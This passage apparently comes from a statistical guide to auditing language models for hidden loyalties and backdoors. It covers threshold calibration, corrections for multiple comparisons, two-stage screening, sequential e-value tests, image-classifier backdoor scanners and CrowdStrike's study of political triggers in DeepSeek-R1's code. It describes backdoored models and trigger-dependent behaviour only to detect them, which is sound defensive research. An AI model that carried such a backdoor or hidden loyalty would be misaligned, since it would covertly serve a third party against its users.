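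If the suspect scores higher than all N clean models the auditor tests, the p-value is 1/(N + 1), the smallest possible, as with the ranking of names. This assumes that a clean suspect would come from the same population as the other clean models. With six clean models, the p-value cannot be below 0.14, and reaching a threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19.

This is an average over all the sets of clean models that the auditor might have drawn. The actual false-alarm rate of one particular threshold can be much higher, if the few models behind it happened to have low scores. The zero-hit formula gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

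| Clean models, none over the threshold | Smallest p-value | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 14 | 0.07 | 19% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 59 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3% |

Lamerton and Roger collected 2,250 answers from their three original models with the five prompting techniques and confirmed none of them as loyal. This is good evidence about those three models. But for estimating how often clean models in general would fail the audit, the sample size is the number of models, which is three, so a failure rate of up to 63% remains possible.

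A threshold set at the highest clean score can rise but never fall as the auditor adds clean models, and a higher threshold makes real loyalties harder to detect. With a larger pool, the auditor can instead set the threshold at a lower-ranked clean score. With 99 clean models, for example, a suspect that scores higher than all but four of them has a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05.

Calibration is much easier when the auditor tests individual inputs, because clean inputs are plentiful. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) screen the inputs to a text classifier by asking it for a label and a short reason, then checking whether the reason is grounded in the text. They set the threshold on 256 clean examples, aiming to reject 5% of clean inputs.

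Liu and Zou use a separate threshold for each label that the classifier can give, because its reasons may look different for different labels. This makes the comparison fairer but the calibration sets smaller. If four labels were equally common, each threshold would depend on 64 examples, and only about three of those would lie above it. When a label has too few examples, they use a common threshold for all labels. They also offer a second check for inputs that pass the first, and calibrate it only on clean examples that also passed the first. An auditor who runs a follow-up test on flagged models should likewise calibrate it on clean models that the first test flagged, since these may be unusual in other ways.

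### Mystery shopping for a backdoor

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, show how an authority could build its own clean models. The authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a model-training company. Because it specifies the data and the training procedure, it can train comparable models itself and check whether the company's model differs from them.

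The study used image classifiers, not language models. A poisoned classifier might label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses while classifying ordinary pictures correctly. The researchers trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned models for each experiment. They scored each model by how far its outputs typically were from the clean models' outputs, and treated a high score as a sign of a backdoor.

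They chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and also appears in the correction for judge errors. J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. They classified each model using a threshold based on the other 27, so that no model's data affected its own threshold.

When the researchers compared outputs on ordinary test images, they classified 26 of 28 models correctly (J = 0.86) on each of two main datasets. With models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the images, they classified all 28 correctly (J = 1.00) in three of four experiments and 26 in the fourth. They calculate that even a perfect score has a 95% lower bound of 0.80 on J. The evidence on false alarms alone is weaker because only 14 of the models were clean. Even if none of those 14 were flagged, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%.

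These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Berta and colleagues chose among 100 combinations of test images, distance measures and averaging methods using the same models that produced the scores. In a later test on 50 separate models, some from simulated attackers who knew the detection method, J fell to 0.39 for ordinary test images and was 0.68 for images generated from the suspect model itself. Enlarging the authority's set from 28 to 180 models raised the second figure only to 0.72, so the small number of models was not the main problem.

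Youden's J also gives false alarms and missed backdoors equal weight. If the two errors behind a J of 0.86 were one false alarm and one missed backdoor, the test would detect 93% of poisoned models and flag 7% of clean ones. If 1 model in 1,000 were poisoned, only 1.3% of the models it flagged would be poisoned. The researchers note that an authority can choose the threshold by a different measure. An authority that plans to accuse companies should first set a limit on false alarms, then choose the threshold that detects the most backdoors within that limit.

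The approach depends on knowing how the company should have trained the model. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a company that saves money by training for less time than agreed could fail the test without having inserted a backdoor. They argue that detecting this is not necessarily a flaw, because undertraining also harms customers, but reporting it as a backdoor would still be a false alarm. They also exclude services that train on private data, because the authority could not train comparable models. This rules out most commercial language models. Cost is another obstacle, and they put it at about 100 times the cost of training a single model.

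### Clean models with a different training history

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows how a threshold can fail when clean models differ from those used to set it. The detector scores small language models by how training changed their weights, and flags a model if its score is above the highest score in a group of clean models. Black-box methods have the same calibration problem, although this detector requires access to the weights.

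The detector flagged every backdoored model and seemed to produce no false alarms, but all the clean models in that comparison used the same training procedure. Khilar then tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. Two of these scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the detector flagged two of six clean models in total.

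Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean model before computing the score. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored one. However, zero false alarms in six models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. Because the fix came after the failure, it also needs testing on new clean models with other training histories. For one of the three model families in the study, the threshold came from a single clean model, so the next clean model of that kind would have an even chance of exceeding it.

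The 1/(N + 1) rule assumes that a clean suspect could have been any member of the calibration group. A supplier may have trained its model for longer, on different documents or in another language, and any of these could change which firms the model recommends. The auditor should therefore include clean models with varied training histories and check whether scores depend on training history. If the supplier will not disclose how it trained the suspect, the auditor cannot tell whether the group includes models trained in a similar way, and a score above every clean model's may only reflect an unusual training procedure.

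## Correcting for many comparisons on a fixed list

Even with an accurate judge and well-matched controls, a search through many candidates will produce some false findings by chance. In 100 independent tests of candidates that have no effect, each at a threshold of 5%, five will pass on average, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. (The running example's figures are slightly lower because its bar of 59 picks is a little stricter than 5%.)

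The corrections below tighten the threshold as the list grows. They differ in the kind of error they limit and in whether they still work when the tests depend on one another. They all assume that the auditor fixed the list of candidates before seeing any answers.

### Two error rates for two decisions

Let R be the number of candidates that an auditor reports, and V the number of those that are false positives. The family-wise error rate (FWER) and the false discovery rate (FDR) are then:

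FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The maximum in the second formula sets the share to zero when the auditor reports nothing.

The FWER suits an auditor who intends to accuse a named principal, and the FDR suits one who is listing names to recheck. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, make the same distinction in medicine and industry. They advise controlling the FWER when a trial must recommend one treatment on its own results, and the FDR when researchers are choosing what to investigate next.

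An FDR of 10% is an average over many audits, including those that report nothing, so the share of wrong names on any particular list can differ from 10%. On a clean model every reported name is false, so the share of false reports is 1 if the method reports anything and 0 otherwise, and the FDR equals the FWER. A method that limits the FDR to 10% may therefore produce an entirely false list for up to one clean model in ten. If an authority screened 1,000 models of which one had a hidden loyalty, a method that met this limit could still produce about 100 lists with no correct name on them.

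### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the FWER at or below 5% across 100 tests, the auditor counts a test as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false positive is at most 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. This holds however the tests depend on one another.

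Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never keeps fewer names. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/100, the second with 0.05/99, the third with 0.05/98, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold and keeping the names before it. The divisor can shrink because, if the names kept so far are all real effects, fewer candidates remain that could produce a false positive. The improvement is substantial when many effects are real but tiny in a search for one or two principals, since the threshold rises only from 0.0005 to 0.000505 after the first name.

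### Shuffling all the tests together

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the test results are positively correlated. If 100 tests always gave identical results, they would amount to one test, and a threshold of 0.05 would be enough. Results can be correlated in a loyalty search when the auditor uses the same questions for every candidate, because one oddly worded question may affect every candidate's result.

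The permutation max-T rule adjusts for this overlap by measuring it. Suppose that a suspect and a reference model answer the same questions about every candidate:

1. For each candidate, compute how many more picks it gets from the suspect than from the reference.
2. For each question, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' answers, and apply the same swaps to all candidates. Record the largest lead that any candidate now has.
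3. Repeat this B times.
4. For each candidate, count the shuffles whose largest lead was at least as big as the candidate's real lead. The adjusted p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

The auditor compares the adjusted p-value directly with 0.05, because comparing each candidate with the best of all the shuffled candidates already accounts for the length of the list. This rule guarantees that error rate when no candidate has an effect and the two models' answers are exchangeable. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) point out in *Measurement Under Selection* that the guarantee needs further conditions when some effects are real, for example that a real effect for one candidate doesn't change the chance results of the others.

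### Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the FDR. With m tests and a limit of q, the auditor sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most

i × q / m

and keeps that candidate and all those with smaller p-values. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 5.19 for 100 tests.

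Suppose that the five smallest p-values in a search of 100 candidates are 0.0001, 0.0012, 0.0025, 0.0038 and 0.02, and that the other 95 are all above 0.1. With limits of 5% for the FWER and 10% for the FDR, the p-values have to meet these thresholds:

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.000500 | 0.001 | 0.00019 |
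| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.000505 | 0.002 | 0.00039 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.000510 | 0.003 | 0.00058 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.0005 | 0.000515 | 0.004 | 0.00077 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.000521 | 0.005 | 0.00096 |
| Names kept | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Without a correction, all five names would have passed at 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four because each additional small p-value makes it less likely that the whole group arose by chance. It can also keep a candidate whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the second p-value were 0.0023 instead of 0.0012, it would exceed its threshold of 0.002, but the auditor would still keep that name because the fourth p-value passes. Part of the difference comes from the looser limit, because at 5% Benjamini-Hochberg would also keep only one name.

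The procedure helps less when an auditor is looking for a single principal. The first threshold is then 0.001, which requires 66 picks in 100 questions, compared with 67 for Bonferroni. A principal with a 60% preference reaches 66 picks 13% of the time and 67 picks 9% of the time.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the original procedure limits the FDR when tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high score for a candidate without an effect never makes high scores for the others less likely. Their examples include one-sided comparisons of several treatments with one shared control, if the measurements are normally distributed. An auditor who compares 100 firms with the same control firm is in a similar position, because an unusually low control score makes every candidate's score look higher by comparison.

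The condition fails if the model has to choose one favourite from the whole list, because each pick for one candidate is a pick the others don't get, which makes their scores negatively related. It also fails when the auditor compares every name with every other name, although simulations that Benjamini and Yekutieli cite suggest that the procedure still works there. Their modified version allows any form of dependence, but its thresholds are about five times stricter for 100 tests. Madras and colleagues use a variant based on e-values, another measure of evidence, which also allows any dependence.

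Repantis and colleagues compared several of these rules on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model had to find codes in linked tables, and the researchers tested whether ten properties of the questions, such as needing three lookups instead of one, were associated with errors. On 80 questions, the rules selected different numbers of properties:

| Rule | Properties selected |
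|---|---|
| No correction, threshold 0.05 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, limit 5% | 2 |
| Max-T, threshold 0.05 | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, limit 10% | 6 |

The corrected test selected more properties than the uncorrected one. Six of the ten p-values were small, so the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at 10% was 6 × 0.10/10 = 0.06, which is looser than the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. This can happen when a large share of the list has real effects, and here a large share did because several properties overlapped. It is unlikely in a search for one principal among 100.

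The researchers also shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false. Across 50,000 shuffles for each of three datasets, Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate reported at least one finding 5% to 7% of the time. Their own method, which compares real properties with randomly shuffled decoys, did so 10% to 23% of the time. They say their method does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate, and they do not claim it is better than Benjamini-Hochberg.

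### Which tests to correct together

The result of a correction depends on which tests the auditor counts as one list. Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate this with a 1979 study of children's exposure to lead, which measured 35 outcomes that fell into three groups, including teachers' ratings and intelligence scores. With an FWER limit of 5% applied to each group separately, six outcomes were significant. When all 35 counted as one list, only two were. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, nine were significant either way.

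A loyalty auditor testing 100 candidates in 20 scenarios can correct within each scenario or across all 2,000 tests. Correcting within each scenario at 5% leaves a 64% chance of at least one false accusation against a clean model, if the scenarios are independent. An auditor who plans to publish names should therefore correct across all the tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.000025.

According to Benjamini and Yekutieli, controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) within each of several large groups also controls it overall, unless the groups contain no real effects. This exception matters in a loyalty search because most scenarios may well contain no real effect.

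The auditor can also combine the 20 scenarios into one test per candidate, which brings the list back to 100 tests. This works well for a loyalty that affects every scenario. But if the model picks its principal 65% of the time in one scenario and 50% in the others, the combined rate is 50.75%, and the auditor will almost certainly miss the loyalty.

### Tests that are too small to pass

A corrected threshold can be too strict for a small test to meet. With ten matched pairs, the smallest possible p-value from a sign test is 1/2^10, or 0.00098. The Bonferroni threshold for 100 candidates is 0.0005, so an auditor who tests each candidate with ten pairs will never find a significant result, even if all ten pairs favour the candidate.

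With eleven pairs, a principal can pass only if the model favours it in all eleven, which gives a p-value of 0.00049. A principal that the model favours in 80% of pairs would pass 9% of the time.

Other tests also limit how small a p-value can be. A separate permutation test for each candidate needs at least 1,999 shuffles to reach a p-value of 0.0005, and ranking a candidate among ordinary names needs at least 1,999 of those names as controls. The auditor should work out the smallest p-value the test can produce before running any queries.

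### Testing whether anything is there

A ministry that only wants to decide whether to install a model may not need to know which candidate has an effect. It can use a global test, which combines all the p-values to test the null hypothesis that no candidate has an effect. Rejecting this hypothesis means that at least one candidate probably does, but doesn't identify which.

The simplest global test raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/100. It is suited to detecting a single strong preference, since it ignores the other 99 results.

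Fisher's combination adds up the evidence from every test:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₁₀₀)

If there are no effects, each term contributes 2 on average, so F averages 200. If the tests are also independent, F follows a chi-square distribution with 200 degrees of freedom and exceeds 234 5% of the time. Many slightly small p-values can push F above 234 even if none of them is remarkable on its own.

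Higher criticism counts how many p-values fall below a bar and compares the count with what chance would produce. If i is the rank of a p-value p among m tests, the auditor calculates

(i − m × p) / √(m × p × (1 − p))

for each of the smaller p-values and takes the highest result. In the running example, if twelve candidates reach 59 picks or more, the twelfth has a p-value of about 0.044. Chance would put 4.4 candidates at or below that level, and the formula gives 3.7 standard deviations. Because the method takes the best of many bars, the auditor should set the alarm threshold by simulating clean models. It works best for a small group of candidates with moderate preferences, such as one country's leading firms.

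The choice between the smallest p-value and Fisher's combination matters a great deal. For 100 candidates with 100 questions each, a normal approximation gives roughly these chances of an alarm:

| Global test | One candidate at 70% | Twenty candidates at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 80% | 20% |
| Fisher's combination | 25% | 75% |

Fisher's combination also adds up small errors in the baseline. If a clean model picks every candidate 51% of the time rather than 50%, perhaps because the candidates are slightly better known than their controls, Fisher's test raises a false alarm in more than half of audits. A test based on the smallest p-value does so in about 10% of audits. A ministry that relies on Fisher's test therefore needs a reference model or a set of clean models even more than an auditor who tests names one by one.

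Benjamini and Yekutieli describe another global test, the Simes test, which raises an alarm whenever Benjamini-Hochberg would keep at least one name at the same level. At the 5% level, its false-alarm rate is exactly 5% when the tests are independent and the p-values are continuous. In the worst case of dependence, the rate for 100 tests would be 5.19 times as high, or 26%, but Benjamini and Yekutieli call such cases bizarre and rare in practice.

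### Screening in two stages

Most queries in a large search go to candidates that have no effect. An auditor can avoid many of these queries by testing every candidate briefly, then retesting only the promising ones with new questions.

Suppose that the auditor wants to detect a 65% preference among 100 candidates and to keep the FWER at 5%. By the power formula used earlier, testing everyone at a threshold of 0.0005 takes 187 questions per candidate, or 18,700 in all, for 80% power. The two-stage version works as follows:

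1. Ask 70 questions about each candidate and keep those with a p-value of at most 0.10. A principal with a 65% preference passes about 90% of the time. About ten of the 99 others pass by chance, so the auditor can expect some 11 survivors.
2. Ask about 164 new questions about each survivor, with a threshold of 0.05/11, or 0.0045. The principal passes again about 90% of the time.

The first stage takes 7,000 questions and the second about 1,800, for a total of about 8,800. The overall power is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for less than half the questions. The exact power can differ by a few percentage points because picks come in whole numbers.

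The auditor can divide by 11 instead of 100 in the second stage only because the questions are new. Chance results in the first stage helped select the survivors, but they don't affect the new answers. If the auditor applied the threshold of 0.0045 to the original 70 answers, each of the 99 unaffected candidates would have a 0.45% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one false positive would be about 36%. The auditor can safely combine the answers from both stages if they fix the total number of questions per survivor in advance and keep the threshold at 0.05/100.

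A two-stage design doesn't make up for a search that is too small to detect the effect reliably. If the model's real preference is 60%, both the one-stage and the two-stage search find the principal less than a third of the time.

Repantis and colleagues show how much a finding can shrink on fresh data. They used a public set of questions about long documents to compare Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties. In the first part of the data, 20 properties had a difference of at least 10 percentage points, but only one of these had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. That p-value was 0.008, but with 34 tests Benjamini-Hochberg would keep the finding only at an FDR limit of 28% or more. The difference for that property fell from 36 points in the first part of the data to 5 in the second.

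Their second stage required the difference to have the same sign and to be at least 10 points. In the shuffled datasets, adding this check to Benjamini-Hochberg reduced the chance of any false report to about 1.5%. They stress that the check isn't a significance test and that filtering an FDR-controlled list does not automatically preserve that control. An auditor who wants a guarantee for the final list needs to run a proper test in the second stage and correct for the number of survivors.

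### What image-classifier scanners did about it

Researchers looking for backdoors in image classifiers have faced the same problem since at least 2019. A classifier assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels, and an attacker can make it assign a chosen label to any picture that contains a small pattern. The tester doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so every label is a candidate.

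Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign each label to almost any picture. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the pattern for the target label should be unusually small. They measure how unusual it is with an anomaly index:

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the labels' pattern sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. The scanner flags any label whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

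Wang and colleagues justify the cutoff by saying that a value above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. That probability applies to a single label rather than to a whole model. If sizes are normally distributed, 2.3% of ordinary labels would fall below the cutoff by chance, so the probability of at least one false flag would be 21% for a classifier with 10 labels and 63% for one with 43. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) nevertheless presents an index above 2 as meaning that a model is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. That interpretation does not account for the number of labels or how common backdoors are.

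In the experiments, the scanner found the target label in all six backdoored models. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. If the sizes were normally distributed, chance alone would produce about 29 such flags, and it would be almost impossible for the clean version of the same model to have none, as it did. The sizes are evidently not normal, so the 95% figure is unreliable even for a single label. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra flags are harmless because the scanner can repair all the flagged labels, but an auditor whose flags are accusations against firms cannot repair the false ones in this way.

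The face-recognition scan also used a form of screening. Running the full search on every label took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues stopped the search early, completed it only for the 100 most suspicious labels, and added 100 random labels to estimate the normal range. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target, with nine false flags. However, the second stage continues the same calculation on the same images, so it doesn't independently check the first.

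*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the cutoff sometimes led to very high false-positive rates, and instead measures how well the index separates backdoored from clean models across all possible cutoffs. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) still ranks labels by a score based on the median absolute deviation.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, replaced the cutoff with a p-value for the whole model. They search for the smallest change that turns pictures of one class into another, for every ordered pair of classes. Ten classes give 90 pairs. They take the reciprocal of each change's size, so that a backdoor produces an unusually large number, and fit a curve to the numbers from ordinary pairs. If G is the share of ordinary pairs expected to fall below the largest number, the p-value is

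1 − G^90

The model's p-value is the probability that the largest of 90 independent ordinary numbers would be at least as extreme as the largest one observed. If the most extreme pair exceeds 99.9% of the fitted distribution, its own p-value is 0.001, but the model's p-value is 8.6%, which is too high for an alarm at the 5% level.

The curve must be fitted without the numbers that the backdoor affects. Xiang and colleagues leave out the nine largest, because they found that a backdoor meant for one class often also worked on similar classes, so a single target label could affect up to nine pairs. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), which extends the approach to three-dimensional shapes, warns that excluding only the largest number is unsafe for the same reason. Xiang and colleagues' fit also allows for the possibility that some of the excluded numbers are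 ordinary.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a related method that corrects for multiple comparisons twice. It first computes a p-value for the most extreme pair within each target class, then computes the probability that the smallest of these p-values would be this low by chance.

Xiang and colleagues tested their scanner and four variants of Neural Cleanse on groups of 25 ten-class classifiers. Their scanner raised no false alarms on the clean group, while the Neural Cleanse variants each falsely flagged between one and seven of the 25 models. Zero alarms in 25 models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 11%. Their scanner detected at least 92% of the backdoored models in each group. The default version of Neural Cleanse detected every backdoored model whose trigger worked on all classes, but only 36% and 16% of the models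 in two groups whose triggers targeted a single source class. It wasn't designed for such triggers, so part of the difference between the two scanners comes from the choice of attacks.

A black-box auditor could apply the same idea to 100 candidate principals. The auditor would compute the difference of differences for each candidate, fit a curve to most of the values, and calculate how extreme the largest of 100 ordinary values is likely to be. A fitted curve can give a p-value below 0.01, which ranking the 100 candidates cannot, but only by assuming the shape of a tail that the auditor has barely observed. The method would also fail if the model favoured a large group of allied actors, because the auditor would then be fitting the curve to their values too.

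### CrowdStrike's grid of political triggers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a real search of this kind. The security company tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China but unrelated to the coding task. In one prompt, for example, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

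The grid had 121 configurations of such words, including a plain one with none. CrowdStrike combined each configuration with 50 coding tasks and sent every prompt five times, for 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 answers per model. Comparing each of the other configurations with the plain one gives 120 tests for DeepSeek-R1, and comparing them separately for each task would give 6,000. Including the three other models in the post would bring the 120 tests to 480.

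With no modifiers in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. The post says that several modifiers, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, produced statistically significant deviations. It does not name a significance test or report a correction for the number of comparisons.

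The Tibet result appears to be the largest increase, since the post's headline figure is "up to 50%". If we treat the 250 answers per configuration as independent, the difference from the plain prompt has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0004 for 120 comparisons. If all 120 configurations had a true rate of 19%, the highest would typically score about 25% by chance, only about two points below the observed 27.2%. This calculation doesn't refute the finding. Some coding tasks are probably much harder to do securely than others, and comparing answers to the same task would remove that variation and could make the evidence considerably stronger.

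The measurements also depended on a language model that judged the code. This judge was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had labelled. Those are fewer than one answer per configuration, too few to show that the judge made the same errors whichever group the prompt mentioned.

CrowdStrike's result on refusals hardly needs a correction, because DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases while Western models almost always complied. In a follow-up with a matched control, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group and another for a football fan club. Every Uyghur version had severe vulnerabilities, and the football versions had less serious ones. A second stage should produce fresh evidence of this kind, but the post does not include the number of repetitions.

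CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political content may have given the words negative associations that spread to unrelated tasks. The statistics would be the same either way, because a trigger test measures a change in behaviour, not its cause.

The design would support a much stronger analysis that pools the general settings. The number 121 fits a grid that pairs each of 12 general settings (including no setting) with each of nine political options (including none), plus 13 named organisations that appear alone. Pooling the 12 settings would give about 3,000 answers for each political option and leave only eight comparisons with the neutral option. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 0.00625, and an increase of 4 percentage points would have a p-value of about 0.0001 if the answers were independent.

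## Testing as the data arrive

An auditor who fixes the number of questions in advance asks as many about a candidate that the model plainly doesn't favour as about a real principal. Checking the results along the way and stopping early would take fewer questions, but doing this with ordinary p-values produces many more false positives.

Suppose that an auditor calculates the p-value after every question about a candidate, and reports the candidate as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. With a clean model that picks the candidate half the time, five picks in a row at the start are already enough, because their p-value is 0.031. If that doesn't happen, the auditor gets many more chances:

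| Questions asked | Chance that a clean model has produced a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 100 | about 20% |

In a search of 100 candidates, this auditor would report about 20 unaffected names, compared with four or five from a single test after 100 questions. With no limit on the number of questions, the auditor would eventually report every candidate. Statisticians call this practice optional stopping. P-values and confidence intervals for a fixed sample lose their guarantees under it (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*).

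### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows the auditor to look after every answer. It compares the null hypothesis with one specific alternative, such as a 65% preference for the candidate. The auditor keeps a running measure of evidence:

1. Start at 1.
2. After each answer, multiply by the answer's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the null. A pick for the candidate multiplies the evidence by 0.65/0.5 = 1.3, and a pick for the control multiplies it by 0.35/0.5 = 0.7.
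3. Report the candidate if the evidence reaches 2,000, and drop it if the evidence falls to 0.2.

Seven picks for the candidate in the first ten questions give evidence of 1.3⁷ × 0.7³, or about 2.2. With 108 picks in 166 questions, the evidence is about 2,100 and the auditor reports the candidate. The auditor can report a candidate after 29 questions at the earliest, if it is picked every time, and drops a candidate if the first five picks all go to the control.

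The upper limit is 1/0.0005, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below the Bonferroni threshold for 100 candidates. With the lower limit, the auditor will wrongly drop a candidate with a 65% preference at most 20% of the time.

The average number of questions is approximately the distance to a limit divided by the average step, both in logarithms. For an unaffected candidate, the average step is (ln 1.3 + ln 0.7)/2 = −0.047. The lower limit is ln 0.2 = −1.61, so the auditor drops such a candidate after about 34 questions. For a true 65% preference, the average step is 0.65 × ln 1.3 + 0.35 × ln 0.7 = 0.046. The logarithm of the evidence ends at ln 2,000 = 7.60 in 80% of cases and at −1.61 in the rest. The average endpoint is therefore 5.76, which takes about 126 questions to reach.

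A screen of 99 unaffected candidates and one principal therefore takes about 3,500 questions on average, compared with 18,700 for a fixed-sample search with the same power and 8,800 for the two-stage version. The 3,500 figure assumes that the evidence stops exactly at a limit. In practice the last answer usually carries it past the limit, which adds about a tenth to the total.

### Why the auditor can stop at any time

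Under the null hypothesis, the multipliers 1.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, and their average is 1. The expected value of the running product therefore stays at 1, however many questions the auditor asks. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running measure that gives an e-value whenever the auditor stops, provided the decision to stop uses only the answers so far. Wang and Ramdas (2020) explain the validity of Wald's test in this way in *False discovery rate control with e-values*.

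The evidence can be thought of as money. The auditor starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets 30% of the current total, at even odds, that the model will pick the candidate, so each bet raises or lowers the total by 30%. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and no strategy for betting or stopping can make a profit on average.

Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false positives. For any e-process and any number c, if the null hypothesis is true,

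P(the evidence ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the auditor always stops on reaching c, and this happens with probability q. The final evidence then averages at least q × c. This average cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 1/c. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for one candidate can therefore check after every answer and stop at 1/0.05 = 20. With 100 candidates and a limit of 2,000 for each, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, however the candidates' results depend on one another.

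The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier answers. The auditor can choose the next question based on those answers, but cannot repeat a question whose answer has just favoured the candidate, since even a clean model may give the same answer again.

A wrong baseline also makes the bets unfair. If fame leads a clean model to pick every candidate 52% of the time, the expected number of false names in the screen rises from about 0.04 to 0.25. The auditor can avoid assuming a baseline by asking the suspect and a reference model the same questions and betting only when they disagree. In the earlier sign-test example, where the suspect favoured the candidate in 21 of 30 disagreements, the evidence is 1.3²¹ × 0.7⁹, or about 10. That is too little to report even a single candidate at the 5% level, although the sign test gives a p-value of 0.021 for the same answers. The results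 differ partly because the betting method allows the auditor to stop at any time.

### Preferences smaller than expected

Bets designed for a 65% preference can lose money on a real but weaker one. With stakes of 30%, the evidence tends to grow only if the model picks the candidate more than 57.6% of the time. The next table uses Wald's approximations for the same limits of 2,000 and 0.2:

| How often the model picks the candidate | Chance of a report | Average number of questions |
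|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 34 |
| 55% | 3% | 81 |
| 60% | 42% | 155 |
| 65% | 80% | 126 |
| 70% | 94% | 92 |

The auditor drops a candidate with a 55% preference 97% of the time, so a dropped candidate is not necessarily an unaffected one.

For an even-money bet, the stake that makes the evidence grow fastest is twice the preference, minus 1. This gives 30% for a 65% preference and 10% for a 55% preference. With stakes of 10%, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, and the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference. But dropping an unaffected candidate now takes about 320 questions, because 50% and 55% are close together. The whole screen takes about 33,000 questions, compared with 171,000 for a fixed-sample search.

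An auditor who doesn't know the size of the preference can mix bets, for example by putting half of the initial unit on stakes of 30% and half on stakes of 10%, and never moving money between them. The total is still an e-process, because Polson and colleagues show that any weighted average of e-processes is one. The mixture always has at least half the evidence of the better bet. Making up that factor of two takes about 15 more questions for a 65% preference and about 140 more for a 55% preference.

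With a mixture, the auditor must choose the lower limit carefully. If the auditor drops a candidate only when the total falls to 0.1, both halves must have lost at least 80% of their money, so the chance of wrongly dropping a candidate with either kind of preference stays below 20%. Mixed bets protect against a wrong guess about the effect, but ruling out small effects still takes many questions, again about 320 for each unaffected candidate.

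In adaptive betting, the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next stake. If the model has picked the candidate in 33 of 50 questions, the auditor might estimate a preference of 66% and stake 32% on the next answer. The evidence grows slowly at first, while the estimate is poor.

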